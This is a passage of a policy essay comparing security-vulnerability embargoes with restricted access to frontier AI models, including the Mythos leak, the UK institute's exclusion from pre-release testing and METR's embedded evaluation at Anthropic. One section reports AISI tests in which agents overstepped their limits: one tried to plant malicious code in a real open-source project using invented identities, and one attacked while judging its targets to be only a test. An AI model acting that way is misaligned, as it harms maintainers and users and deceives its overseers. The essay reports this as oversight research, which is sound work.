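| Red Hat, which sells a version of Linux | September or late November | 1 to 4 months |
| Linux's processor specialists | October for part of Meltdown, 21 December for Spectre | 13 days for Spectre |
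| CERT/CC | On publication, 3 January 2018 | None |

Gleixner says Red Hat heard in September, but Red Hat's Christopher Robinson says nobody officially informed his team until the end of November. Both could be right if some engineers knew before the company's security team did.

The insiders couldn't share what they knew with each other either. Gleixner recalls that Intel had a separate team for each Linux company and that the companies weren't allowed to talk to each other. Nobody worked on protecting web browsers until late October, when Microsoft told the others that it had built a working attack through a browser. Cooperation improved after the companies met in person in early November. Google's Matt Linton said that until then "we were all afraid to talk to one another". A Google engineer explained his workaround for Spectre to Microsoft, a direct competitor.

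Linux developers write code in public, and this gradually gave the secret away. In October, they posted patches that separated the memory of the kernel, the core of the operating system, from that of ordinary programs. In November, the researcher Alex Ionescu noticed the same change in a test version of Windows. The redesign slowed computers down, and neither Microsoft nor the Linux developers had explained why they were making it. In late December, an AMD engineer asked Linux to exempt AMD's processors and described in public the kind of attack the redesign prevented. The Register reported a serious flaw in Intel's processors on 2 January. Intel responded the next day, and the details came out six days before the agreed date of 9 January.

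### Who paid for the exclusions

The Linux developers had less than two weeks over Christmas to deal with Spectre. Gleixner counted three competing sets of patches, all of them broken, and summed up the discussion as "five people eight opinions". The developers didn't know how different processors behaved, and he sent a list of questions demanding yes-or-no answers. He said the ten days after publication were worse than all the earlier work on Meltdown because so little documentation existed.

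Companies with much longer notice also made serious mistakes. Intel had known for seven months, yet its processor updates made some computers unstable. Microsoft's first Meltdown patch for Windows 7 let any user take complete control of the machine, which was worse than the flaw it fixed. In *Complex Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities*, his testimony to the US Senate for CERT/CC, Manion (2018) blamed both the difficulty of the problem and the lack of time. Exclusion therefore explains the confusion over Linux better than it does the bad patches in general.

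Excluding CERT/CC confused the public more directly, because organizations rely on it for advice about new flaws. In its first notice, CERT/CC told people to replace their processors. Only a new design could fully remove the flaws, but there were few unaffected processors to buy, and CERT/CC soon changed its advice to installing updates. Early news stories also treated the problem as Intel's, although Spectre affected AMD and Arm processors too. According to Manion, the public attention arguably exceeded the real risk, and many organizations neglected more urgent problems while they tried to understand this one. He advised cloud companies to take the flaws seriously, but thought individual users might gain little from the updates. He said operators of industrial equipment shouldn't install them without a lot of testing.

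Manion had an interest in arguing for wider notice, since the companies had left out his own organization. Even so, he called their process "reasonably successful" and faulted them mainly for worrying too much about leaks. He thought they should have told the US government sooner. The companies could fairly reply that governments are customers and regulators, and that telling one would be unfair to the rest. Microsoft already had a program that gave some governments five days' notice of flaws, but this embargo broke six days early, before that notice was due.

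CERT/CC routinely tells more people than the chipmakers did. Manion knew of only a few leaks by organizations CERT/CC had notified in 30 years and tens of thousands of cases. That record is encouraging, but most of those secrets were much less valuable to an attacker than Meltdown. Manion doubted that such a big secret could have survived a long embargo, whoever was in it.

### How embargoes break

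A member of an early-access program can leak what it learns. The Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP) gives security companies details of flaws shortly before the patches come out, so that they can update their own products. In March 2012, attack code for a Windows flaw appeared on a Chinese website within days of the patch, and the researcher who had discovered the flaw recognized his own test data in the code. Microsoft concluded that Hangzhou DPTech Technologies, a MAPP member, had broken its confidentiality agreement, and expelled the company.

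In July 2025, attackers began exploiting flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, about a day before Microsoft released its first patches. Microsoft investigated whether a MAPP partner had leaked again. The timing was suspicious but didn't prove a leak, because a researcher had demonstrated an attack on SharePoint at a public hacking contest that May, and others might have looked for the same flaws. Microsoft later stopped giving some Chinese companies sample attack code.

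A member can also patch early, and people may then disagree about whether that broke the embargo. In 2017, the researcher Mathy Vanhoef discovered KRACK, a set of flaws in the encryption that protects most Wi-Fi networks. OpenBSD published a fix at the end of August, about seven weeks before the public announcement. In *Vulnerability Embargos Are Dead*, Jericho accuses OpenBSD of breaking the embargo with no regard for other vendors.

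Vanhoef's own account is more favorable to OpenBSD. He told the project about the flaw in July, when he expected to publish around the end of August. Theo de Raadt, OpenBSD's leader, objected that making open-source developers hold back a finished fix for a month discourages them, and Vanhoef agreed to let OpenBSD patch quietly. The publication date moved to October only after that, when CERT/CC became involved. Vanhoef later regretted the compromise, because anyone who read the fix might have worked out the flaw, and said that in future he would notify OpenBSD closer to publication. Manion cites KRACK as an example of why coordinators sometimes withhold notice from a vendor whose policy doesn't fit the embargo. Withholding notice may protect other vendors' customers, but it leaves OpenBSD's users less protected.

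Outsiders can discover an embargoed flaw without a member's help if the fix is public. In spring 2026, Hyunwoo Kim reported a flaw called Dirty Frag to the Linux kernel's security team under an embargo. The fix appeared in Linux's public code without any mention of security. Brad Spengler, who often points out such changes, linked to it without comment. Another researcher, who uses the name _SiCk, worked out the fix's purpose, wrote a working attack and published it on 7 May, five days before the embargo was due to end. He said he had no inside information. Kim then released his own details because the secret was out. _SiCk had called the flaw "Copy Fail 2", so people could briefly have thought there were two flaws.

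A secret can also get out by accident. Phoenix Technologies published its notice about a group of flaws called LogoFAIL on 28 November 2023, eight days before the agreed date, and later took it down. Jericho estimates that a couple of dozen people at a single company may see a vulnerability report, including managers, lawyers and executives.

Choosing members carefully reduces the first kind of leak and perhaps the accidents, but it doesn't stop people who read public code or find the same flaw independently. Jericho recalls a Windows flaw from 2009 that at least six parties discovered separately, and he expects AI tools to make such coincidences more common. If he is right, long embargoes will protect users less, but outsiders will still wait as long for the evidence.

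### Mythos gets out

Reporters at Fortune learned of Claude Mythos Preview before Anthropic announced it, because a security lapse had left details about the model in a publicly accessible database, according to *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

The next failure involved the model itself. On 21 April, Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a few people in a private online forum had been using Mythos Preview regularly since 7 April, the day of the announcement. Bloomberg relied on documents and a person who feared reprisal. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorized access through an outside vendor's systems. The group reportedly hadn't used the model for cyberattacks.

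David Lindner, the security chief of Contrast Security, said a leak was "bound to happen", because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. Simple arithmetic supports the general point. Suppose each organization has a 1% chance of letting the model out, independently of the others:

chance that nobody lets it out = 0.99<sup>number of organizations</sup>

If each organization independently has a 1% chance of leaking a secret, the chance that none of them leaks it is about 90% with Glasswing's 11 launch partners, 61% with the 50 or so initial partners and 13% with the 200 that had joined by June. Nobody knows the real risk for each organization, and it could be far below 1%. Microsoft's Eric Doerr said that thousands of people worked on Meltdown and Spectre for more than six months, and that he was shocked the secret had lasted so long. For a secret known to 2,000 people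 to have an even chance of lasting, each person's independent chance of leaking it would have to be about 1 in 2,900.

Lindner went further and said that if a random forum had access, China must have it too. But the forum's success showed only that Anthropic's controls had a hole, not who else had found it. A leak of access is also easier to contain than a leak of information, because Anthropic runs the model on computers it can control and can cut off an intruder, whereas people who have read a published attack will still know how it works.

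### The UK institute and Mythos 5.1

AISI had tested Anthropic's models for years and, according to the company, had received them at several stages of development. On 1 September 2026, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners without giving it to AISI first. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* relays the Financial Times' report that comparable American organizations did get access, and that British officials feared American AI companies were turning protectionist.

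AISI had recently given Anthropic an unwelcome result. In tests in July, AI agents took 19 unauthorized actions across 10 of 122 runs, and 17 of those actions involved Mythos 5, the previous model. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that one agent tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project and invented identities to persuade a maintainer to accept it. A human rejected the code, and investigators found no real-world harm. AISI had turned off the developers' safeguards against cyberattacks and allowed internet access, so the setup didn't reflect commercial use.

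Anthropic then reported that, in its own simulations, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5. AISI had found the original problem but couldn't check the claimed improvement before the launch. AISI could test the public version, Fable 5.1, but that version blocks much of the security work in which the problem had appeared. A later test could still find faults, but too late to change the safeguards before customers had the model.

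Anthropic didn't explain the decision. It said in its launch post that Mythos 5.1 was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and that the company was working with the US government to add domestic and international partners quickly. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026) notes that Anthropic hadn't connected the decision to AISI's July findings. The timing is consistent with retaliation, but there is no other evidence for it.

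A better explanation emerged on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked both Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. Because the request covered OpenAI's models too, it is hard to explain as Anthropic's revenge. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, says the aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. An unnamed senior official said the request was made "because they're American companies" and that the same policy had applied to every new frontier model. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reports that the request also covered Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which had come out two days earlier.

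The official's account doesn't fit everything that happened, though. AISI had tested Mythos 5 in July, when that model was also restricted to selected American organizations. It had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release in the first week of September, within days of missing out on Mythos 5.1. American testers may have finished with those two models first, or the policy may have been newer or looser than the official suggested.

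Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, reported in July that the Trump administration was already dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Critics who want developers to stop controlling access weren't asking for this, since a government that picks the partners can exclude a good checker as easily as a company can.

Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called the exclusion a "worrying precedent" and said that AISI had more overall capacity than its American counterpart, CAISI. If he is right, the policy gave priority to the institute with less capacity. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, argued that an institute that waits for companies to volunteer their models "has no teeth", and wanted governments to make testing compulsory. Britain could require tests before a model goes on sale there,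 but Anthropic wasn't selling Mythos 5.1 in Britain. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute expected more exclusions, because the US government increasingly treats the country's lead in AI as a security asset.

The White House soon changed its mind. On 12 October, The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) relayed a Telegraph report that developers could again share models with AISI before release. The same day, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said he was "very confident" AISI would be able to test the latest models. Stan (2026), in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*, reports that when Bloomberg asked whether the arrangement would last, Narayan said a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

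AISI's dependence on American goodwill didn't keep it from publishing more about Mythos 5. On 23 October, less than two weeks after the reversal, it published *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), which describes simulations that recreated the July incident. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models.

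### What leaks do to verification

A leak can quickly settle whether a flaw exists. After Matasano published Kaminsky's method in 2008, his critics could see for themselves that he was right, and anyone who doubted Dirty Frag could run _SiCk's code on a spare computer. A leaked model settles much less, because people who fear being identified are badly placed to run and publish a fair comparison with rival models. The forum users had access to Mythos Preview without a contract, which no independent researcher had, but readers would have had little reason to trust them.

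The leak did disprove Anthropic's separate claim that only selected organizations could use Mythos Preview. That had been untrue since the first day, but the public didn't learn this until two weeks later, from a news report. An outside audit of who was using the model might have caught the problem sooner, but a test of the model's hacking skill or a review of its findings would not have.

Leaks also make people check in a hurry, which went badly with the Linux patches for Spectre. This is as good an argument for wider notice as it is for stricter secrecy. The Linux developers were in trouble because Intel told them so late, and a few more weeks of notice would have helped them even if the secret had still come out on 3 January.

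The evidence that leaks lead developers to narrow access is mixed. Vanhoef said he would give OpenBSD less notice, and Microsoft cut back what some MAPP partners received. Anthropic paused some external cybersecurity evaluations after AISI's July tests, though that was a containment failure rather than a leak. But Glasswing's largest expansion came shortly after the unauthorized use of Mythos Preview. Anthropic has reasons to keep admitting partners after a security failure, because they find flaws it wants fixed and may become paying customers. It has fewer such reasons to keep admitting evaluators, who mainly produce criticism.

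## What evaluators inside AI companies may see and publish

In October 2026, Anthropic announced that six people from METR, the nonprofit evaluator, had access to its systems similar to its employees' access. OpenAI made agreements with four evaluators a month later. Supporters of restricted access had wanted evaluators to see this much. But if an evaluator can see almost everything and publish very little, the public still can't check the conclusion and has to trust the evaluator instead of the company.

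METR's November report on how much AI has sped up Anthropic's research is the best test so far of whether such a conclusion is worth having. Anthropic showed METR a great deal, but then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

### From testing models to reading company documents

In April 2025, METR had a few weeks to test OpenAI's o3 before its release. METR warned that it had tested the model in relatively little time and with only simple supporting software. A model's failure in such a test may just mean that the testers ran out of time to find an approach that worked.

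In summer 2025, before OpenAI released GPT-5, it answered an "assurance checklist" of questions from METR. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the answers made METR more confident that its test results weren't misleading.

In October 2025, for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared both redacted and unredacted drafts of its argument that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little risk of sabotage. An evaluator with both versions can judge whether the redacted passages would change a reader's mind. A month later, METR (2025) described plans to assess whole companies instead of single models.

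In February 2026, Anthropic argued that the risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. After reading company documents, METR (2026) publicly disagreed with Anthropic's argument, though it agreed with the conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR considered weak evidence because the sample was small and the questions were too coarse. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

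METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if it had only the report's evidence. It concluded that the risk was very low because of its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the lack of public reports of the model automating a key field. METR expected Anthropic to revise the report and wrote a second review to cover the changes, but it recommended reading the original review.

Anthropic could still block some of METR's reviews. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the company could veto their review of 20 October or redact any part of it. It did neither. METR made minor changes after hearing from Anthropic and kept all its conclusions. But readers see only the reviews that Anthropic doesn't veto, so they can't tell from a mild review whether it has blocked a harsher one. The reviewers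 also worked only from Anthropic's internal Risk Report, so they could judge the company's argument but not investigate the facts behind it.

### The new terms

METR agreed to do the October review before Anthropic announced better terms, and the review came out five days after the announcement. Under the new terms, Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

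OpenAI took longer to settle its terms. On 12 September, Sam Altman promised evaluators desks, badges, laptops and the right to publish. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training* that the company's announcement ten days later named no evaluator and set no terms of access.

In mid-November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) named four embedded evaluators: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

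| | METR's review of 20 October | METR at Anthropic, new terms | OpenAI's four evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Anthropic's internal Risk Report | Much like an employee's | Within each agreed scope |
| Who selects the evaluator | Anthropic | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Payment | METR takes no fee | METR takes no fee | METR takes no fee |
| Publication | Anthropic could veto it | No veto | Independent, but OpenAI can ask for a delay |
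| Redaction | Any part | Narrow categories | Confidential information |

The publication terms improved most. The developer still chooses the evaluator in every case, and OpenAI's right to redact could be broad in practice, since most of what an embedded evaluator learns is confidential. OpenAI has more evaluators, but the four groups have separate scopes and would check each other's work only if two of them examined the same question.

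Payment varies more than the table shows. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Yet it is paying Accenture, another of its embedded evaluators, at least $1 billion over five years, according to Constantin. When it announced the arrangement, Anthropic acknowledged that the money should come from pooled or government sources, which don't exist yet. Accenture is also a major customer for Anthropic's coding product, which gives it another reason to stay on good terms with the company.

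### How METR measured Anthropic's progress

In its public Risk Report of August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. Outsiders can't check this by testing a model, because the claim is about what happens inside the company. METR studied the question at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use.

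METR started this work two months before Anthropic announced its new terms. The access exceeded METR's expectations, although Anthropic could refuse individual requests (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models, so it relied on scores that Anthropic had recorded. It also learned when each model had become available to most Anthropic employees, which let it place a model that Anthropic never released on the same timeline as the public ones.

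The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of an index by Epoch AI, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how quickly the scores rose before and after October 2025:

acceleration = rate of increase since October 2025 ÷ earlier rate of increase ≈ 1.9

At that rate, Anthropic made roughly two years of its former progress in one year. But the figure depends heavily on how the index measures difficulty. A score that combines many tests has no natural unit, so an analyst has to decide how much harder one task is than another. Placing the hardest tasks further apart makes the newest models appear to have improved more. METR tried several assumptions about these gaps, and most fitted the data about equally well.

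| Basis | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |
| Anthropic's index, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's index, other assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers | 1.4 times |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, so the real uncertainty is larger. The estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes other developers' models, which METR said could be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than others. If Anthropic happened to progress slowly during the baseline period before late 2025, a return to its normal pace would look like acceleration. The benchmarks mostly contain well-specified tasks with clear answers, many of which the newest models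 already solve, so the results may not carry over to messier work.

### How much of the speedup comes from AI

METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models didn't explain the acceleration. It judged that factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the increase. If the rate has doubled and that share is right, then without AI's help Anthropic would be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR called the 80% figure substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff didn't agree on the share.

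Interviewees gave different accounts of the speedup. According to Brinsa, one researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that they now try far more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest reason. In informal polls on the office chat, staff estimated that Anthropic's strongest internal model had sped up their work about twelvefold on average.

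METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, but they don't have to contradict its estimate. Suppose that improving a model takes equal amounts of desk work and waiting for training runs. If AI makes the desk work 12 times faster and the runs take as long as before, the whole process speeds up much less:

1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 12) ≈ 1.8 times

METR also found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers reported "signs of life". The finding is therefore narrower than some headlines implied. It supports the claim that AI helps people build models faster, but not that models already build their successors without people.

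### What Anthropic redacted

For this report, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a broader right than the one it described in October. METR could say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether the conclusions depended on what was removed. METR also listed the important evidence in a table that shows what it could and couldn't discuss. Readers can compare this table with the published findings to see where they have to rely on METR most.

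| Subject | What METR published | What readers didn't get |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of progress | Benchmark trends that include unreleased models | Key intermediate measures |
| Sources of progress | The judgment that training compute doesn't explain the speedup | Estimates of progress in algorithms |
| Share due to AI | An overall estimate of about 80% | Figures for each stage of training |
| Bottlenecks | No obvious obstacle to further acceleration within a year | The details behind that judgment |
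| Future models | A general warning that progress could speed up further | Anthropic's forecasts |

AI research may stop accelerating if it soon runs short of computing power or good ideas. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) highlights METR's finding that no obvious bottleneck would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic redacted the analysis, so outsiders can't tell whether METR overlooked an obstacle or dismissed one too quickly.

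Anthropic justified the redactions by saying that the information could speed up other AI developers. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive. METR reported this reasoning without endorsing it, and said readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

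The reason is plausible, since a rival that knew which training methods were improving fastest, or where Anthropic expected to get stuck, could plan its own research better. People who fear an AI race have grounds to keep such information private, and so does a company protecting its lead. Both motives would lead to the same redactions, so readers can't tell from the redactions which motive mattered more.

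It is also hard to say which result Anthropic would have preferred. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, note that the company was about to sell shares to the public and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called in September for developers to slow down. A high estimate might attract investors, but it would also draw attention to the difference between Amodei's advice and his company's pace.

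### The threshold Anthropic may have crossed

METR's companion review, published the same day, is easier to assess because it compares the private and public versions of Anthropic's August report. In the private version, Anthropic was less certain that the speedup was below a factor of two. Its central estimate was just below two, and it thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but it added, "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

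Using figures in the private version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97 times. According to Brinsa, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy uses a factor of two as a threshold. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

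Cotra (2026) sets out the policy's two conditions in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and the increase must plausibly be due to AI. Anthropic had told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra works at METR but hadn't taken part in the assessment or seen the unredacted report. She concluded from the public version that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

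Her conclusion depends on the baseline. METR compared current progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, but the policy's baseline is the fastest sustained rate before AI made much difference. If that rate was 20% higher than METR's baseline, an acceleration of 1.9 times would fall to about 1.6 times (1.9 ÷ 1.2), which is below the threshold. METR's more cautious statement that a crossing was plausible fits the published evidence better.

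Deep access helped the public most here, because nobody outside Anthropic could otherwise have known that its private report expressed less certainty than its public one. But the information came out nearly four months after the date of the models it described, which is a long delay if AI research is really going twice as fast.

### A conclusion that outsiders can't reproduce

Readers of the November assessment also got a second opinion from people without Anthropic's financial stake in the answer. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026; RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems), the METR team hadn't expected substantial acceleration. That the team changed its mind makes its conclusion a little more convincing than if it had found what it predicted. The team also disclosed that its members didn't all agree.

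The published scores for unreleased models are evidence that outsiders couldn't have collected. Mowshowitz points out that with public models alone, someone could argue that Anthropic made a single jump with Mythos and otherwise kept to its old pace. The scores for newer internal models make a lasting change in pace more likely. Readers can inspect the trend and argue about the baseline, but they have to trust that Anthropic ran its tests properly and gave METR all the relevant scores.

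Readers can't repeat the rest of METR's reasoning. METR says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organizations were very unsure about it. Another competent group could therefore look at the same documents and reach a different estimate. As Cotra warned, readers have to trust METR's judgment as well as its honesty.

### Whether METR can hold Anthropic to account

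In September, before the new terms and the November report, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. He wrote that METR isn't meaningfully independent, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research center that hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw if the rules for financial auditors applied to it.

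The November assessment supports part of his complaint. One member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work. The assessment also took only about six person-months of work over eleven weeks. That is very little for judging the pace of research at a leading AI company, though six people with continuing access could do considerably more.

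His point about authority is harder to answer. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, but Anthropic dropped the check midway through. METR hadn't reached any conclusion, so there is no evidence that the company was hiding a bad result. But Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, and a bank can't normally cancel part of its own examination.

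METR can reply that Gyges's argument doesn't explain what METR published. In May it criticized Anthropic's evidence, and in November it contradicted the company's public account of the speedup. It told readers about the redactions and the canceled check, and acknowledged that it could lose access in future for criticizing redactions. Publishing findings can make some of a company's statements harder to believe, even though an evaluator can't force the company to act on them.

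Cotra accepts a different criticism of evaluators' work, that it is too early to speak of "verifying" or "auditing" much of what companies say about losing control of AI, because the science is new and companies rarely make claims precise enough to verify. If she is right, bank examiners are a poor model for METR, because they apply settled rules and METR still has to work out how to measure the risk. Other scientists would normally criticize such a method, and they need the evidence to do so. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, has similarly said that repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes.

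Charnock and colleagues suggest ways to give embedded evaluators more influence without making them regulators. Evaluators would work continuously and publish detailed reports at least every quarter. A company would have to tell evaluators why it refused any request for information and publish its response to their recommendations. Evaluators could take serious unresolved concerns to the company's board or, eventually, to a government body. Under these terms, Anthropic could still have canceled the check on its computing power, but it would have had to explain why.

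Congress already has a stronger power, the subpoena. Mowshowitz was willing to accept the redactions in order to get any report at all, but he supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that lawmakers subpoena Anthropic, and he thinks they should ask for METR's full report. Lawmakers could then have other experts examine the evidence in private, without needing Anthropic to choose them.

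## Rules that keep embargoed claims checkable

METR agreed beforehand that Anthropic could withhold METR's full evidence, so Congress would need a subpoena to see it. A better agreement might have let outsiders check more. Defenders of early access expect good terms to fix most of the problems critics raise, but the critics doubt it. Software security offers some evidence, because people in that field have run private lists under written rules for years, and they often wrote those rules after something had gone wrong.

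### A private list with a 14-day limit

For years, distributors of Linux and similar systems shared details of unpublished security flaws on a private mailing list called vendor-sec. In March 2011, Marcus Meissner, who ran the list, announced that an intruder had broken into its server and had probably been reading the mail since January or earlier. The break-in exposed flaws that most Linux users couldn't yet patch. After the announcement, the intruder came back and wrecked the machine, and Meissner closed the list.

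Openwall, a security project led by Alexander Peslyak (Solar Designer), set up two replacements. The better known is linux-distros, and Openwall's *Operating system distribution security contact lists* sets out its rules. For example, a researcher who finds a flaw in a compression library ideally tells the library's developers first, so that a fix is ready. She then writes to the list and proposes a publication date at most 14 days away. The server encrypts her message separately for each member, and the members prepare their updates. On that date, she must describe the flaw on a public list, oss-security, in enough detail for non-members to fix it too.

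The embargo limit has changed little. Openwall (2012) extended it to 19 days for flaws reported on a Thursday or Friday, so that they could be published early in a week. It is now a flat 14 days, with a preference for less than seven. A slow company therefore can't delay everyone else for months, and a skeptic never has to wait long for the evidence.

Members may use what they learn only to fix the flaw for their users or, in rare extreme cases, to protect the systems those users depend on most. They can't hint at the flaw to customers or to colleagues who don't need to know. A member that leaks must immediately tell the reporter and the list, then investigate and report how far the information spread. Anthropic may have a similar rule for its partners, but the public learned two weeks late, from Bloomberg, that outsiders were using Mythos Preview.

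Openwall also publishes its entry criteria. An applicant must have users outside its own organization and at least a year's public record of releasing security fixes within ten days of a flaw becoming public. Someone already on the list, or a long-standing participant in oss-security with no ties to the applicant, must vouch for it. Openwall discusses applications on the public list, where anyone can object. Members must also help run the list, and Solar Designer counted 22 jobs they could take on in *accepting new members to (linux-distros) lists* (2017).

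The process worked quickly in March 2024, when the programmer Andres Freund found that somebody had hidden a back door in xz, a compression program used throughout Linux. He told the private list on 28 March and published a detailed account the next day, so other researchers could then analyze the malicious code themselves. But this was an unusually easy case for a short embargo, because distributors could go back to an older version of xz instead of waiting for a patch.

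Compulsory publication has been harder to enforce. Openwall used to require anyone who had shared an exploit with the list to publish it within seven days of announcing the flaw. Openwall (2023) acknowledged that some people didn't read the rules before posting, and that others changed their minds, either on their own or because of their employers. Stanley (2023), in *linux-distros list policy and Linux kernel, again*, replied to Solar Designer's suggestion that some people took the list to be permanently private. A dispute with the Linux kernel's security team made enforcement harder still. Solar Designer (2022) wrote in *linux-distros list policy and Linux kernel* that people had felt discouraged from enforcing the policy at all.

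Solar Designer relaxed the rule in September 2023 (*linux-distros list policy and Linux kernel, again*). Reporters can now delay or withhold an exploit, although the policy encourages them to publish it within 30 days. They must still describe the flaw. This is a sensible compromise, since a good description and a patch are usually enough to confirm that a flaw exists, but outsiders find its severity harder to judge without a working exploit.

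Openwall normally treats a flaw as public once the fix is in public code, but it makes exceptions for some Linux kernel fixes that don't look like security fixes. These exceptions are risky because a stranger can recognize such a fix, which is how the Dirty Frag embargo failed.

### Admission, dates and deadlines

Xen revised its policy after the lobbying of 2012. The policy opens the project's private list to public hosting providers, large users, companies that sell Xen-based systems and distributors of operating systems that support Xen. Applicants write to a public mailing list with evidence that they qualify, and the security team may not admit anyone who leaves out the required information. Xen also publishes the members' names.

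Xen announces the number and release date of an advisory before publishing the details. In September 2014, Amazon had to reboot just under a tenth of its cloud servers because of a Xen flaw that was still secret. Customers knew that advisory number 108 was due on 1 October, and Xen published it that day. Attackers could learn almost nothing from the number, but if the advisory had never appeared, customers could have seen the gap in the numbering. AI companies could number their pending claims in the same way.

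Open criteria can make a list longer and therefore more likely to leak. They also work best when a factual test, such as whether a company sells hosting, determines who needs the information. Competence to evaluate an AI model is harder to test, so a developer applying published criteria would have more room for judgment than Xen has.

The Linux kernel's developers wrote a process for handling hardware flaws in 2019, after Intel had kept engineers from different Linux companies apart during the response to Meltdown and Spectre. The processor maker now contacts a small kernel team, which sets up an encrypted mailing list for that flaw, brings in the developers it needs, and tells the processor maker who they are. The team doesn't sign nondisclosure agreements. Instead, everyone involved follows a published memorandum of understanding. This process lets engineers from rival companies work on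 the same patches.

The new process involves the right people, but secrecy still causes problems. In July 2022, Linus Torvalds, who leads Linux development, postponed a release by a week after developers merged the fixes for Retbleed, another processor flaw. Because of the embargo, the fixes had not gone through the automated tests that catch mistakes in public code. This was a much smaller problem than the confusion over Spectre, though Retbleed also took less work to fix.

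A neutral coordinator, rather than the finder or the vendor, can choose who is told early. CERT/CC, for example, decides whom to notify about a software vulnerability and by default publishes it 45 days after first trying to contact the vendor, whether or not a patch exists. It has had few leaks in 30 years, which suggests that wide notice can be safe. But its dispute with NGS Software shows that a coordinator can lose the trust of people who report vulnerabilities when it tells paying sponsors early. No comparable body distributes restricted AI models to evaluators.

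In 2021, vendors took an average of 52 days to fix the bugs Project Zero reported, down from about 80 three years earlier. The team's 90-day deadline probably helped, but many vendors were also improving their update systems during those years.

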